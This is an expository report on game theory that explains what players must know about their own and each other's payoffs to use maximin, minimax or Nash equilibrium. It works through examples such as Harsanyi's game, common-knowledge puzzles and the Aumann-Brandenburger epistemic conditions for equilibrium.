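# What players must know about payoffs for maximin, minimax and Nash equilibrium

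## Games, payoffs and kinds of knowledge

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several people do. Maximin, minimax and Nash equilibrium are three of its accounts of how players will or should act. A maximin strategy maximizes a player's own worst-case expected payoff, a minimax strategy minimizes the best expected payoff the opponent can get, and a Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can raise their expected payoff by changing only their own strategy. These concepts require different information about what the players want, and real players often lack some of it.

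Ruth and Carl must each choose an action without seeing the other's choice. Ruth picks a row of the table and Carl picks a column. Each cell shows how many euros they receive, with Ruth's amount first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 4, 4 | 8, 3 |
| **Down** | 3, 8 | 7, 7 |

Ruth and Carl can both see the table. Each knows how they feel about the four outcomes but isn't sure how the other feels. Carl may want as much money as he can get, or he may dislike getting 8 while Ruth gets 3. How should each of them play, and what would they need to learn about each other first?

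Ruth needs to know only her own payoffs to use maximin, and only Carl's to use minimax. Nash equilibrium usually involves both players' payoffs, but how much the players must know depends on how they reach it. Reasoning their way to an equilibrium takes considerable knowledge about each other, while settling into one through repeated play can take much less. The main theorems about equilibrium do not require common knowledge of payoffs, which game theorists long assumed and which is hard to achieve when preferences are uncertain. Maximin and minimax do not necessarily describe people better when that knowledge is missing, because only some people respond to uncertainty with caution, and minimax makes sense mainly when the players' interests are opposed.

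### From a table of money to a game

A game consists of players and, for each player, a set of actions and a payoff function. The payoff function assigns a number, the player's utility, to every combination of the players' actions. Money may be part of what a player values, but game theory concerns only the players' evaluations of what happens, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*. The table above is a game form, which gives the actions and the material outcomes they produce but not the players' evaluations of those outcomes.

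The same game form can yield quite different games. *Does mutual knowledge of preferences lead to more equilibrium play?* (Brunner, Kauffeldt and Rau, 2017) reports an experiment that used this table and describes two of the possible games. Suppose first that Ruth and Carl are selfish, so that each one's utility depends only on their own money and rises with it. If Carl goes Left, Up gives Ruth 4 and Down gives her 3. If he goes Right, Up gives her 8 and Down gives her 7. Up is therefore strictly dominant for her, meaning better whatever Carl does, and Left is likewise strictly dominant for Carl. They end up with 4 each, although both would rather have 7 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the textbook case of individual incentives leading two people to a result they both dislike.

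Now suppose that the euro amounts in the table stay the same, but each player prefers 7 apiece to taking 8 and leaving the other with 3. An action is a best reply if no other action gives the player a higher expected payoff against what the others are doing. Down is now Ruth's best reply to Right, and Right is Carl's best reply to Down, so mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium. Up and Left may well form an equilibrium too. They do if each player prefers 4 apiece to receiving 3 while the other receives 8.

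If Ruth is selfish and Carl is not, Ruth plays Up. Carl would have matched her cooperation, but he now does best to play Left. His own preferences do not determine his best choice, so he also needs some idea of hers.

How firm an idea depends on his expected payoff, the average of his utilities weighted by the probabilities he gives to Ruth's actions. Those probabilities make up his conjecture about her, and he is rational, in the sense that game theorists use, if he chooses the action with the highest expected payoff given that conjecture. To put numbers on it, let Carl's utility be his euros minus half a unit for every euro by which he finishes ahead of Ruth. Taking 8 and leaving her 3 is then worth 5.5 to him, and the other three outcomes are worth what they pay him. If he thinks Ruth will play Down with probability p, then:

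- Left gives him 4(1 − p) + 5.5p, or 4 + 1.5p.
- Right gives him 3(1 − p) + 7p, or 3 + 4p.

Right is better when p is above 2/5. If Carl minded being ahead twice as much, at one unit per euro, the threshold would fall to 1/5. A ranking of the outcomes therefore contains less information than a payoff function. Someone who knew only that Carl ranks 7 apiece first could not tell how confident he must be before he cooperates. Brunner and colleagues asked their subjects only for rankings, so they could not compute mixed-strategy equilibria.

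A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions. For instance, Ruth could use a random device that selects Down with probability 2/5, and Carl would then expect 4.6 from either column. If she shares his tastes and he selects Right with probability 2/5, neither can gain by changing, so the pair of mixed strategies is another Nash equilibrium. People seldom randomize their decisions, but the probabilities can also describe beliefs. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, treat a player's mixed strategy as the other players' uncertainty about what that player will do. Ruth chooses a definite action, and "Down with probability 2/5" describes what Carl expects of her.

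All this assumes that Carl's utility depends only on the two amounts of money. If Carl would share with a generous Ruth but punish a greedy one, the assumption fails, because his ranking of the outcomes would change with his opinion of her. Brunner and colleagues make this simplifying assumption explicitly, as does most work that turns a table of payments into a game.

A zero-sum game has two players, and any gain in utility for one is an equal loss for the other. General-sum games do not have this restriction, so the players may have interests in common, as Ruth and Carl do in preferring 7 each to 4 each. Because the distinction concerns utilities rather than payments, a game in which the two payments always add up to ten euros is not zero-sum if either player has a taste for even splits.

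### Knowing one's own payoffs, and what the other player knows

Game theorists usually assume at least that players know their own payoffs. But a used-car buyer may not know what the car is worth to him, because only the seller knows the condition of the gearbox. Aumann and Brandenburger handle such cases by defining a player's payoff as what the player expects to get from each combination of actions, which may differ from what the player actually gets. Since people know their own expectations, players then know their own payoffs almost by definition.

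Knowledge of other people's payoffs comes in levels. A fact is mutual knowledge if everyone knows it, whether or not they know that others know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class of students who have each heard separately that the instructor will be late. This is mutual knowledge, even though each student may think that nobody else knows. Once a student says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

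An announcement can matter even when it tells people only what they already know. An example is a puzzle that the mathematician J. E. Littlewood published in 1953, which the same entry retells as a story about a barbecue. Suppose two diners both have sauce on their faces. Each sees the other's face but not their own, so each knows that at least one face is dirty. The cook now tells them this, and adds that he will keep ringing a bell until everyone with a dirty face has wiped it. At the first ring nobody moves. At the second, both reach for a napkin. Each has reasoned that if their own face were clean, the other diner would have seen no sauce, worked out from the cook's words who was dirty, and wiped at the first ring. Neither could reason this way before the cook spoke, because each knew that someone was dirty but could not be sure that the other knew it.

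The same gap can arise with payoffs, and it can cost the players money. Suppose Ruth and Carl both have the tastes just described, with half a unit lost for every euro of advantage, and Ruth's tastes are common knowledge. Carl has written his on a form. The organiser shows Ruth the form with probability 1/3, and Carl does not find out whether she has seen it. If she had not seen it, she would think him very probably selfish and play Up. In fact she has seen it, so both players know that both prefer to cooperate if the other does. But Carl thinks there is only a 1/3 chance that Ruth has seen the form, so he expects Down with probability at most 1/3, which is below his threshold of 2/5. He plays Left. Ruth, if she follows his reasoning, expects Left and plays Up. They get 4 each instead of the 7 each they could have had, even though neither is mistaken about what the other wants.

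*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) gave the definition of common knowledge that economists use. For each person, the definition sorts the possible states of the world into groups of states that this person cannot tell apart. A path starts at the true state and moves to any state that one of the two people cannot distinguish from it, then to any state that the other cannot distinguish from that one, and so on, alternating between them. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every state that such a path can reach. In the true state here, Carl is not selfish and Ruth has seen the form. Carl cannot tell this state from one in which he has the same tastes but she has not seen the form. In that state, Ruth could not rule out a selfish Carl. Two steps therefore lead to a state in which "Carl is not selfish" is false. The fact is mutual knowledge but not common knowledge, because Carl does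 not know that Ruth knows it. The paper gives a similar example with four states, in which two people know each other's probability estimates, but one of them cannot be sure that the other does.

KE denotes the event that everyone knows E, which is mutual knowledge of E. If everyone also knows KE, then KKE holds too. E is common knowledge when KE, KKE, KKKE and so on all hold. Aumann proved that for two people the definition by paths is equivalent to the endless list of "he knows that she knows" statements. He also described an ordinary way for common knowledge to arise, in which two people are both present when something happens and each sees the other there. If the organiser had handed Ruth the form with Carl looking on, the trouble over the 7 euros would not have arisen.

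The philosopher David Lewis had introduced the term seven years earlier, in his book *Convention* (1969), but defined it differently. As Vromen (2023) explains in *Reasoning with reasons*, a fact is common knowledge in a group, on Lewis's definition, if some state of affairs meets three conditions: everyone has reason to believe that the state of affairs holds, it indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe it holds, and it indicates the fact to everyone. Ruth and Carl reading the form together would be such a state of affairs. If the members of the group also have reason to think that they share background information and standards of inference, then everyone has reason to believe the fact, has reason to believe that everyone has reason to believe it, and so on without end. These are reasons that people could act on if they thought about it, so nobody has to hold infinitely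 many thoughts. Lewis later called the term unfortunate, because the definition doesn't guarantee that what people commonly "know" is true.

The word "know" is also used loosely. In the theorems that connect knowledge with Nash equilibrium, knowing something means giving it probability 1. Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, prefer to call this certainty, and many philosophers would call it belief. Under Aumann's 1976 definition, nobody can know a falsehood, because the true state is always among the states a person considers possible. The probability-1 definition is weaker, since it lets a player be certain and wrong. For example, Carl "knows" that Ruth is selfish if he has no doubt of it, even if she is not. Aumann and Brandenburger chose the weaker sense deliberately, because their theorems state sufficient conditions for equilibrium, and if probability 1 is sufficient,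 so is infallible knowledge. "Know" has the weaker sense from here on.

### How known payoffs became the standard assumption

In *Games and Decisions* (1957), an early and widely read textbook, R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa stated as a standard assumption that each player knows the rules of the game and the utility functions of all the players. Taken literally, this is mutual knowledge, since it does not specify what players know about one another's knowledge. There was no settled vocabulary for that question until Lewis and Aumann supplied one.

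A stronger assumption came with the vocabulary. In 1987 Aumann wrote that any model a theorist uses must be common knowledge among the players, since otherwise "the model is insufficiently specified, and the analysis incoherent". Ken Binmore and Brandenburger reported in 1990 that game theorists typically treated the structure of the game as common knowledge. On that view, the theory does not cover Ruth and Carl with their table of euros until someone describes their uncertainty about each other in a larger model that they do share.

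Five years later Aumann and Brandenburger quoted both statements and withdrew them. Their theorems about Nash equilibrium had not used common knowledge of the payoff functions. Aumann and Brandenburger still used a formal system for describing what players believe, and one can always treat that system as common knowledge. But they regarded it as a language for talking about the situation, and concluded that nothing about the real world has to be common knowledge among the players.

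## What each rule needs as input

In the table of euros, Up is both Ruth's maximin strategy and her minimax strategy. It never leaves her with less than 4 or Carl with more than 4. This holds whether they are selfish or both lose half a unit for every euro of advantage, so their table cannot show that the two rules use different payoffs. A game that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1964 does show this difference. It also shows that, oddly, the probabilities a player uses in a Nash equilibrium may depend only on the opponent's payoffs.

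### The definitions

The players are Row and Column, with payoff functions u₁ and u₂. If Row uses the mixed strategy s and Column uses t, their expected payoffs are u₁(s, t) and u₂(s, t).

- Row's maximin strategy is the s that maximizes the minimum, over all t, of u₁(s, t). That maximum is her security level.
- Row's minimax strategy is the s that minimizes the maximum, over all t, of u₂(s, t).
- A pair (s\*, t\*) is a Nash equilibrium if u₁(s\*, t\*) ≥ u₁(s, t\*) for every s, and u₂(s\*, t\*) ≥ u₂(s\*, t) for every t.

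Column's maximin and minimax strategies follow by exchanging the roles.

The definition of Row's maximin strategy uses only her own utility function, u₁. *Minmax and Maxmin* (2007), a set of University of British Columbia lecture slides, finds the strategy by replacing Column's utilities with the negatives of Row's and solving the resulting zero-sum game. Row's equilibrium strategy in that game is her maximin strategy in the original. She still needs to know which actions Column has, because the minimum is taken over them. She must also know her own payoffs, which requires knowing something about Column's preferences if she cares how pleased he is rather than how much he is paid.

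Row's minimax strategy uses only u₂, so she could work it out without having decided what she wants for herself. Nash equilibrium uses u₁ in one inequality and u₂ in the other, so checking that a pair of strategies is an equilibrium requires both functions. But the definition is a test for pairs of strategies and does not specify what Row must know to play her part.

### Two meanings of "minimax"

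Many writers use "minimax" for what this report calls maximin. In *Some thoughts on the minimax principle* (1972), Aumann and Michael Maschler apply the word to a player's own optimal strategy in a zero-sum game, and in *Some interesting properties of maximin strategies* (2011), Pruzhansky writes "maximin (minimax) strategies" even for non-zero-sum games. This usage makes sense if one counts losses instead of gains, because minimizing the maximum loss also maximizes the minimum payoff. Other writers, including UBC, reserve "minimax" for keeping the opponent's payoff low.

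In a zero-sum game, both meanings of minimax pick out the same strategies. Because u₂ = −u₁, the most Column can get against s is minus the least Row can get from s, so a strategy that minimizes Column's best payoff also maximizes Row's worst payoff. In general-sum games, the two meanings usually pick out different strategies. From here on, minimax means minimizing the most the opponent can get.

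Sources also differ on what "minimax value" means. UBC defines Row's minimax value as the most that Column can get against Row's minimax strategy. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) uses the phrase for the lowest cap that Column can put on Row's payoff. With mixed strategies, this cap equals Row's security level, as John von Neumann proved in 1928. Minimax regret is a different rule. It minimizes a player's largest shortfall from what she could have had, and it uses only her own payoffs.

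### Harsanyi's game

Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 4 | 2, 0 |

Let Row play Top with probability p. Her expected payoff is 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p if Column plays Left, and 2(1 − p) = 2 − 2p if he plays Right. The first amount rises with p and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal, at p = 1/4. Row's maximin strategy is therefore to play Top with probability 1/4, which gives her an expected payoff of 3/2 whatever Column does.

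If Column plays Left with probability q, his expected payoff is q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − q against Top and 4q against Bottom. These are equal at q = 2/5, which guarantees him an expected payoff of 8/5.

No cell of the table is a Nash equilibrium. From Top and Left, Column would switch to Right. Row would then switch to Bottom, Column back to Left, and Row back to Top. An equilibrium must therefore be mixed, and a player mixes only between actions with the same expected payoff. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row's actions have equal expected payoffs when 3q = q + 2(1 − q), so q = 1/2. If Row plays Top with probability p, Column's actions have equal expected payoffs when p + 4(1 − p) = 2p, so p = 4/5. Row's expected payoff is then 3/2 and Column's is 8/5.

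In equilibrium, the players' expected payoffs equal the amounts that maximin guarantees them, although the strategies are quite different. Harsanyi called such games unprofitable, and theorists have argued about whether maximin is the better choice in them. Row's equilibrium mixture gives her 3/2 on average only if Column plays his equilibrium strategy. Hargreaves Heap and Seven point out that she gets just 0.4 from it if he plays Right.

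Changing one payoff at a time shows which ones each strategy depends on. The first change raises Column's payoff in the bottom left cell from 4 to 6. The second restores that payoff to 4 and raises Row's payoff in the top left cell from 3 to 5. The table gives Row's probability of Top and Column's probability of Left.

| | Row, maximin | Row, equilibrium | Column, maximin | Column, equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
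| Original game | 1/4 | 4/5 | 2/5 | 1/2 |
| Column's 4 becomes 6 | 1/4 | 6/7 | 2/7 | 1/2 |
| Row's 3 becomes 5 | 1/6 | 4/5 | 2/5 | 1/3 |

By definition, a player's maximin strategy changes only when that player's own payoffs change. In the mixed equilibrium, each player's probabilities depend on the other player's payoffs. If Top becomes more attractive to Row, she does not play it more often, but Column plays Left less often, by just enough to make her indifferent again.

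### The general two-by-two case

Tennenholtz (2011), in *Competitive Safety Analysis*, derives formulas for any game of this shape. Let Row's payoffs be a, b in the top row and c, d in the bottom row, and let Column's be e, f and g, h. A mixed maximin strategy gives Row the same amount against Left as against Right:

pa + (1 − p)c = pb + (1 − p)d, so p = (d − c) / (a − b − c + d).

In a mixed equilibrium Column must make Row indifferent between Top and Bottom:

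qa + (1 − q)b = qc + (1 − q)d, so q = (d − b) / (a − b − c + d).

Both equations contain only Row's payoffs, but the first gives Row's probability and the second gives Column's. Column's payoffs supply the other two:

- Row's equilibrium probability of Top is (h − g) / (e − f − g + h).
- Column's maximin probability of Left is (h − f) / (e − f − g + h).

Substituting either of the first two probabilities gives Row the same expected payoff, (ad − bc) / (a − b − c + d), which is why both payoffs in Harsanyi's game are 3/2. Tennenholtz proved that the two payoffs are equal in every two-by-two game without ties or dominated actions, provided that the player's maximin strategy is mixed. In one of his examples, two users each send a message over a fast line or a slow one. A message is worth 1 on the fast line and 0.8 on the slow line, and half as much if both users pick the same line. Each user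 picks the fast line with probability 2/3 in the mixed equilibrium and 4/9 under maximin. The expected payoff is 2/3 in both cases, but only the maximin strategy guarantees it whatever the other user does.

Row can calculate the 4/5 in her equilibrium mixture from Column's payoffs alone, but she needs her own payoffs to know whether the equilibrium is mixed. If the 0 in Harsanyi's table became a 3, Top would be better for Row whatever Column did, so she would play it for certain and he would reply with Right.

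In Harsanyi's game, 4/5 is also Row's minimax strategy. For any p, Column gets 4 − 3p from Left and 2p from Right, and he will take the larger. The first payoff falls as p rises and the second increases, so the larger is smallest where they are equal, at p = 4/5. Row therefore limits Column to 8/5 by making him indifferent, as she must also do in equilibrium.

A player's equilibrium strategy need not be a minimax strategy. In Hargreaves Heap and Seven's version of the stag hunt, both players get 4 if they cooperate and 2 if neither does, while a lone cooperator gets 1 and the other player gets 3. The game has a mixed equilibrium in which each player cooperates half the time and expects 5/2. But if Row cooperates with probability p, Column gets 1 + 3p from cooperating and 2 + p from not cooperating. Both amounts rise with p, so Row minimizes Column's payoff by never cooperating, which limits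 Column to 2. Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that a player's equilibrium strategy is minimax exactly when the opponent's equilibrium payoff equals the opponent's security level. This condition holds for both players in Harsanyi's game, but not in the mixed equilibrium of the stag hunt.

### Comparing utilities

A payoff function has no natural unit or zero point. Doubling all of Column's utilities changes neither the preferences they represent nor any maximin, minimax or equilibrium strategy. None of the three rules requires anyone to judge whether a payoff of 3 to Row is more than a payoff of 2 to Column.

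A player who wants to be as far ahead of the opponent as possible does need such a comparison. Hargreaves Heap and Seven call this rule relative-maximin. It replaces Row's payoff with u₁ − u₂ and Column's with u₂ − u₁, which turns any game into a zero-sum game, and then applies maximin. They regard it as changing what the players want, not how they decide. In Harsanyi's game, Row's payoffs become 2 and −2 in the top row and −3 and 2 in the bottom row. Her best guarantee is to trail by no more than 2/9 on average, which she gets by playing Top with probability 5/9. Doubling Column's utilities moves that probability to 9/14 without changing anyone's preferences over the cells, so the answer is meaningful only if the two utility scales share a unit.

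A rival often cares about having more money than the other player. This is an ordinary preference over the outcomes in the game form. A player with this preference can read both amounts off the table and does not need to know how the other player feels.

### Rankings and intensities

Mixed strategies require cardinal payoffs, meaning numbers that express how much better one outcome is than another. A player who considers only pure strategies needs only a ranking of the outcomes. Row's worst outcome is 0 from Top and 1 from Bottom, so a ranking of the four cells is enough to identify Bottom as her pure maximin action. A ranking of Column's outcomes likewise identifies Top as her pure minimax action, since it holds him to 2 rather than 4. But Bottom guarantees her only 1, while the mixture, which she can't find from a ranking alone, guarantees 3/2.

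Rankings are also enough to check whether a cell is a Nash equilibrium, but there may be no such cell, as in Harsanyi's game. Hargreaves Heap and Seven examined the 60,480 distinct symmetric games with three actions per player and no ties in the ranking. They found that 7.41 percent have no pure equilibrium and 59 percent have more than one. In every one of these games, each player has exactly one pure maximin action and one pure minimax action.

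Maximin needs more information than equilibrium does in one respect, because Row must compare outcomes under Left with outcomes under Right. To find her best replies, she only has to compare 3 with 1 under Left and 0 with 2 under Right. Suppose both her payoffs under Right rise by one unit, so that her payoffs are 3, 1 in the top row and 1, 3 in the bottom row. Her best replies and both equilibrium mixtures stay the same, but her maximin probability of Top rises from 1/4 to 1/2, and her guarantee rises from 3/2 to 2.

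Hargreaves Heap and Seven use this freedom to show that, for any equilibrium of any finite two-player game, one can adjust the payoffs in this way so that each player has a pure maximin action guaranteeing exactly the original equilibrium payoff. The adjusted game has the same equilibria. Therefore, even a complete record of how someone replies to each of the opponent's actions may be enough to find the equilibria without revealing that person's maximin strategy. Finding a maximin strategy requires the player's own full payoff function and nothing from the opponent's.

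### Calculation and coordination

With more actions, the algebra above becomes a linear program, a standard optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. Row looks for the largest number v such that some mixture gives her at least v against each of Column's actions. The minimax program is similar but uses Column's payoffs instead of Row's.

Nash equilibrium is harder to compute. According to *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026), Chen, Deng and Teng proved that finding an exact equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, which places it among the hardest in a class of problems that always have a solution but no known efficient method for finding it. *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* (2025) explains that even finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard for some fixed margins of error. Some three-player games with whole-number payoffs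 have only one equilibrium, and all of its probabilities are irrational. These results describe the worst case as games grow large, so they have little bearing on a game with four cells. Hargreaves Heap and Seven themselves caution that the contrast in computation does not establish that people find maximin more natural.

Knowing both payoff functions and having unlimited computing power may still not be enough to reach a Nash equilibrium, because many games have several. Hargreaves Heap and Seven construct a game with exactly two equilibria, one paying the players 4 and 2 and the other 3 and 5. If each player picks a strategy from a different equilibrium, both get 0. If they choose between the two at random, each averages 1.75, which is less than the 2 that maximin guarantees each player. To do better, they need a shared expectation of which equilibrium they will play, and the payoffs don't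 provide one. Maximin avoids this problem because a player with several maximin strategies can choose any of them and keep the same guarantee, whichever strategy the opponent picks.

### Punishing someone whose payoffs are unknown

Minimax is important even for players who would rather cooperate. When the same players meet repeatedly, each may keep to an agreement because the other threatens to punish any breach. The harshest lasting punishment is a minimax strategy, which holds the offender to the lowest payoff the punisher can enforce. The punisher needs to know the offender's payoffs to choose this strategy, but may not know them.

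A player can sometimes punish another without knowing which payoff function the other has. Ruth doesn't need to know whether Carl is selfish or dislikes being ahead, because Up holds him to 4 in either case. Forges and Salomon (2014) call this a uniform punishment strategy in *Bayesian Repeated Games and Reputation*. They call each payoff function a player might have a "type". A punishment is uniform if it holds every type of the victim to that type's minimax level or less, whatever action the victim takes.

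One of their examples concerns two colleagues, one of whom should represent their department at a meeting. If either goes, both gain 1. Anyone who stays away also keeps their time, whose value θ only they know. Going always brings 1, and staying away brings at least θ, so each can guarantee themselves the larger of 1 and θ. A colleague who refuses to go limits the other to exactly that amount, whatever θ is.

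A single mixed strategy can also be the harshest punishment for every type a player might be. In another example, from a 1992 paper by Koren, a player has a favourite action and is one of two types. The flexible type gets 3 if both players choose that action, 1 if both choose the other action, and 0 if they fail to match. The stubborn type gets 3 from the favourite action whatever the opponent does. If the opponent chooses the player's favourite action with probability 1/4, the flexible type can get at most 3/4. The stubborn type can always get 3, so the same mixture is the harshest punishment for both.

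Harsanyi's game shows how this can fail. Suppose Row doesn't know whether Column values the bottom left cell at 4 or at 6. Then no single mixture holds both types of Column to their minimax levels. The minimax strategy against the first type plays Top with probability 4/5 and limits his expected payoff to 8/5. Against the second type, the probability is 6/7 and the limit is 12/7, or about 1.71. If Row uses 4/5 and faces the second type, he plays Left and gets 2 instead of 12/7. If she uses 6/7 and faces the first type, he plays Right and gets 12/7 instead of 8/5.

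Over many rounds, Row can do better by reacting to Column's play. She sets a ceiling for each type and keeps a running average of what that type would have earned from the play so far. When either average exceeds its ceiling, she weights the two types by how far each is above its ceiling and plays the minimax strategy against the weighted average of their payoffs. With equal weights, for example, the uncertain payoff counts as 5 and she plays Top with probability 5/6. David Blackwell's 1956 approachability theorem gives the ceilings she can enforce in the long run. In this game, she can hold the first type to about 1.61 and the second to about 1.72 at the same time, each about 0.01 above the minimax levels of 1.60 and 1.71. Any fixed mixture that held the first type to 1.61 would let the second earn more than 1.97. According to Forges and Salomon, Koren used punishments based on approachability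 to describe the equilibria of two-player repeated games in which each player knows only their own payoffs and cares only about the long-run average.

Being able to punish does not ensure that an equilibrium exists. Forges and Salomon return to the two colleagues and suppose that each is either normal, with time worth some ω between 0 and 1, or greedy, with time worth much more than the meeting. A normal colleague who meets a greedy one must do nearly all the attending, since the greedy one would otherwise prefer to stay away and do without a representative. A normal colleague therefore gains by posing as greedy, because a normal partner will then attend and the impostor will get nearly 1 + ω. For two normal colleagues to prefer honesty, each would have to get about that much from it. This would require a total of nearly 2 + 2ω, but together they can get at most 2 + ω, so no equilibrium exists.

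If greedy people value their time highly enough and each colleague thinks the other is very probably normal, the repeated game has no Nash equilibrium, even though a uniform punishment is available. This result holds only if players care solely about their long-run average payoff. If they give later rounds even slightly less weight, equilibria exist, including some in which each colleague holds out, hoping the other will give in first.

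### Inputs and guarantees

The figures are for Row in the original version of Harsanyi's game.

| Rule | Payoffs used | What is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Row's own | Row expects at least her security level, 3/2, whatever Column does |
| Minimax | Column's | Column expects at most 8/5, whatever he does; Row's own payoff has no protection beyond the lowest her mixture can yield, 0.4 |
| Nash equilibrium | Both players' | Row expects at least her security level if Column plays his part; otherwise she may get as little as 0.4 |
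| Relative-maximin | Both players', on a common scale | Row trails Column by at most 2/9 on average, whatever he does |

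## What players must know for Nash equilibrium: the theorems

Aumann and Brandenburger worked out how little players could know and still be sure to be in equilibrium. They found that two players need no common knowledge of anything. Many game theorists had assumed common knowledge of both the payoffs and the equilibrium strategies. David Kreps and Robert Wilson wrote in 1982 that an equilibrium in Nash's sense supposes that strategies are "common knowledge" among the players, and Aumann and Brandenburger list about a dozen other works with similar remarks. Ruth plays her part because Carl plays his, and he plays his because she plays hers. This regress resembles common knowledge, which makes the assumption plausible.

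### Knowing what the others will do

Aumann and Brandenburger begin by observing that if each player is rational, knows their own payoff function, and knows what the others will do, then their choices form a Nash equilibrium. This is because a rational player who knows the others' choices picks a best reply to them, and a Nash equilibrium is a combination of best replies. Nobody has to know anyone else's payoffs, or even that anyone else is rational. For example, a driver who knows that everyone else keeps to the right will keep to the right too, without needing to know the others' preferences.

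A coordination game illustrates this. Ruth and Carl want to choose the same action, and both would prefer it to be High.

| | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| **High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Ruth and Carl both choose Low, and each is certain the other will. Ruth also thinks there is a 1/2 chance that Carl considers her equally likely to play High or Low. If he did, High would give him an average payoff of 1 and Low only 1/2, so his choice of Low would be irrational. So Ruth thinks there is a 1/2 chance that Carl is irrational. This doesn't change her choice, because Low is the best reply to Low whatever his reasons. She could also be wrong about his payoffs, and the two would still be in equilibrium.

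Ruth and Carl choose at the same time, so neither can see what the other is doing. They may still know from a convention or a long history of playing together. Otherwise, Ruth has only a conjecture about Carl's choice, and the observation does not apply.

### Two players who know each other's conjectures

Aumann and Brandenburger's Theorem A covers this two-player case. If each player knows both payoff functions and both conjectures, and knows that both players are rational, then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. Ruth's conjecture about Carl serves as his mixed strategy, and Carl's conjecture about Ruth serves as hers.

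The proof starts with any action that Carl thinks Ruth might choose, say Down.

1. Carl gives Down a positive probability. He gives probability 1 to three further statements: that Ruth is rational, that she has a certain payoff function, and that she has a certain conjecture about him.
2. A statement with positive probability must be compatible with three that have probability 1. So there is a possible situation in which all four are true, and Ruth, being rational and having those payoffs and that conjecture, plays Down.
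3. Down is therefore a best reply to that conjecture under those payoffs. This is a fact about the numbers, and it holds whatever Ruth really does.
4. Carl has the right payoffs and the right conjecture in mind. Ruth knows her own payoffs and her own expectations, so if she and Carl both know what these are, they cannot be wrong.
5. The same argument works for every action that Carl thinks Ruth might choose and, with the roles exchanged, for every action that she thinks he might choose. Each conjecture gives weight only to best replies to the other, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

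Step 4 shows that knowing conjectures is a stronger requirement than it sounds. Dekel and Gul point out that two people can both be certain of something false, but not if it concerns the conjecture of one of them. Assuming that both players know the conjectures therefore means assuming that each is right about the other's conjecture.

The theorem requires only that payoffs be mutual knowledge, as they were in the earlier story about the form. Ruth and Carl played Up and Left there, which is a Nash equilibrium given their tastes, as the theorem implies it must be if each has followed the other's reasoning. Because the payoffs were not common knowledge, they played this equilibrium instead of the better one.

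### Why one's own payoffs are not enough

The preliminary observation requires players to know only their own payoffs. Theorem A requires more. Aumann and Brandenburger state this without giving an example, but the table of euros is one.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 4, 4 | 8, 3 |
| **Down** | 3, 8 | 7, 7 |

Suppose Ruth is selfish, so Up is dominant for her. Carl loses half a unit for every euro by which he finishes ahead, and Ruth knows this. But Carl is certain that Ruth cares only about how much money he gets. If she did, she would play Down whatever he chose, because Down gives him 8 euros instead of 4, or 7 instead of 3, depending on his move. So he expects Down and plays Right, which he values at 7, rather than Left, which he values at 5.5. Ruth predicts this, plays Up and gets 8 euros.

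Both players are rational, and each is certain that the other is. Carl is certain of this because Down is the rational choice under the payoffs he believes Ruth has. Each also knows the other's conjecture. Carl knows that Ruth expects Right, and Ruth knows that Carl expects Down. But Down and Right are not an equilibrium of the game they are playing, since against Right Ruth gets 7 from Down and 8 from Up. The proof of Theorem A fails here because Carl is wrong about Ruth's payoff function.

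The same problem can arise if Carl is unsure of Ruth's payoffs rather than certain of something false. Suppose he knows that a quarter of the people he might meet are selfish and the rest care only about his income. He then expects Down with probability 3/4, above his threshold of 2/5, and again plays Right. He has made no mistake, and both players still know the conjectures and each other's rationality. But if Ruth is selfish, their game has only one equilibrium, Up and Left, and Carl's conjecture is not part of it.

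They have reached an equilibrium of a larger game that includes the chance of meeting either kind of Ruth. In what economists call a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each kind of player chooses a best reply, given the probabilities of the kinds they may be facing. Polak's *Epistemic Conditions for Bayesian Nash Equilibrium, and Common Knowledge of Rationality* gives sufficient conditions for players' beliefs to form such an equilibrium.

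The conclusion of Theorem A can also fail if the players are rational but do not know that about each other. Suppose Carl knows that Ruth is selfish but thinks she is irrational and will play Down anyway. The conjectures are again Down and Right, which are not an equilibrium, even though both players are rational.

### What the theorem does not promise

Theorem A is about what players expect, and the actions they choose may still not form an equilibrium. The coordination game has a third equilibrium, in which each player chooses High with probability 1/3. The expected payoff is then 2 × 1/3 for High and 1 × 2/3 for Low, so both actions are rational. If Ruth and Carl have these expectations and know it, she may choose High while he chooses Low, and both get nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) concludes that the theorem does not characterize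 equilibrium play. An observer who sees players fail to coordinate in a single round also can't conclude that their expectations were out of equilibrium.

The conditions are sufficient for equilibrium but not necessary. As Aumann and Brandenburger put it, people can blunder into an equilibrium without anybody knowing much of anything. If Ruth and Carl each toss a fair coin to choose between High and Low, they reach one of the two pure equilibria half the time. Still, every Nash equilibrium can arise in a situation that satisfies the conditions. When both players know the payoffs and the conjectures, the conjectures form an equilibrium if and only if both players also know that both are rational.

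The demanding condition is that players know each other's conjectures. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a woman buying a car. The salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and she knows those statistics, so she knows what he expects of her. He may not know that she knows, in which case the knowledge is mutual but not common. They add that they do not want to make too much of this example. In *A one-person doxastic characterization of Nash strategies*, Perea (2007) argues that players who have not communicated beforehand have no reason to be right about each other's beliefs. Defenders of the assumption reply that a shared history or culture can replace communication, especially in coordination games.

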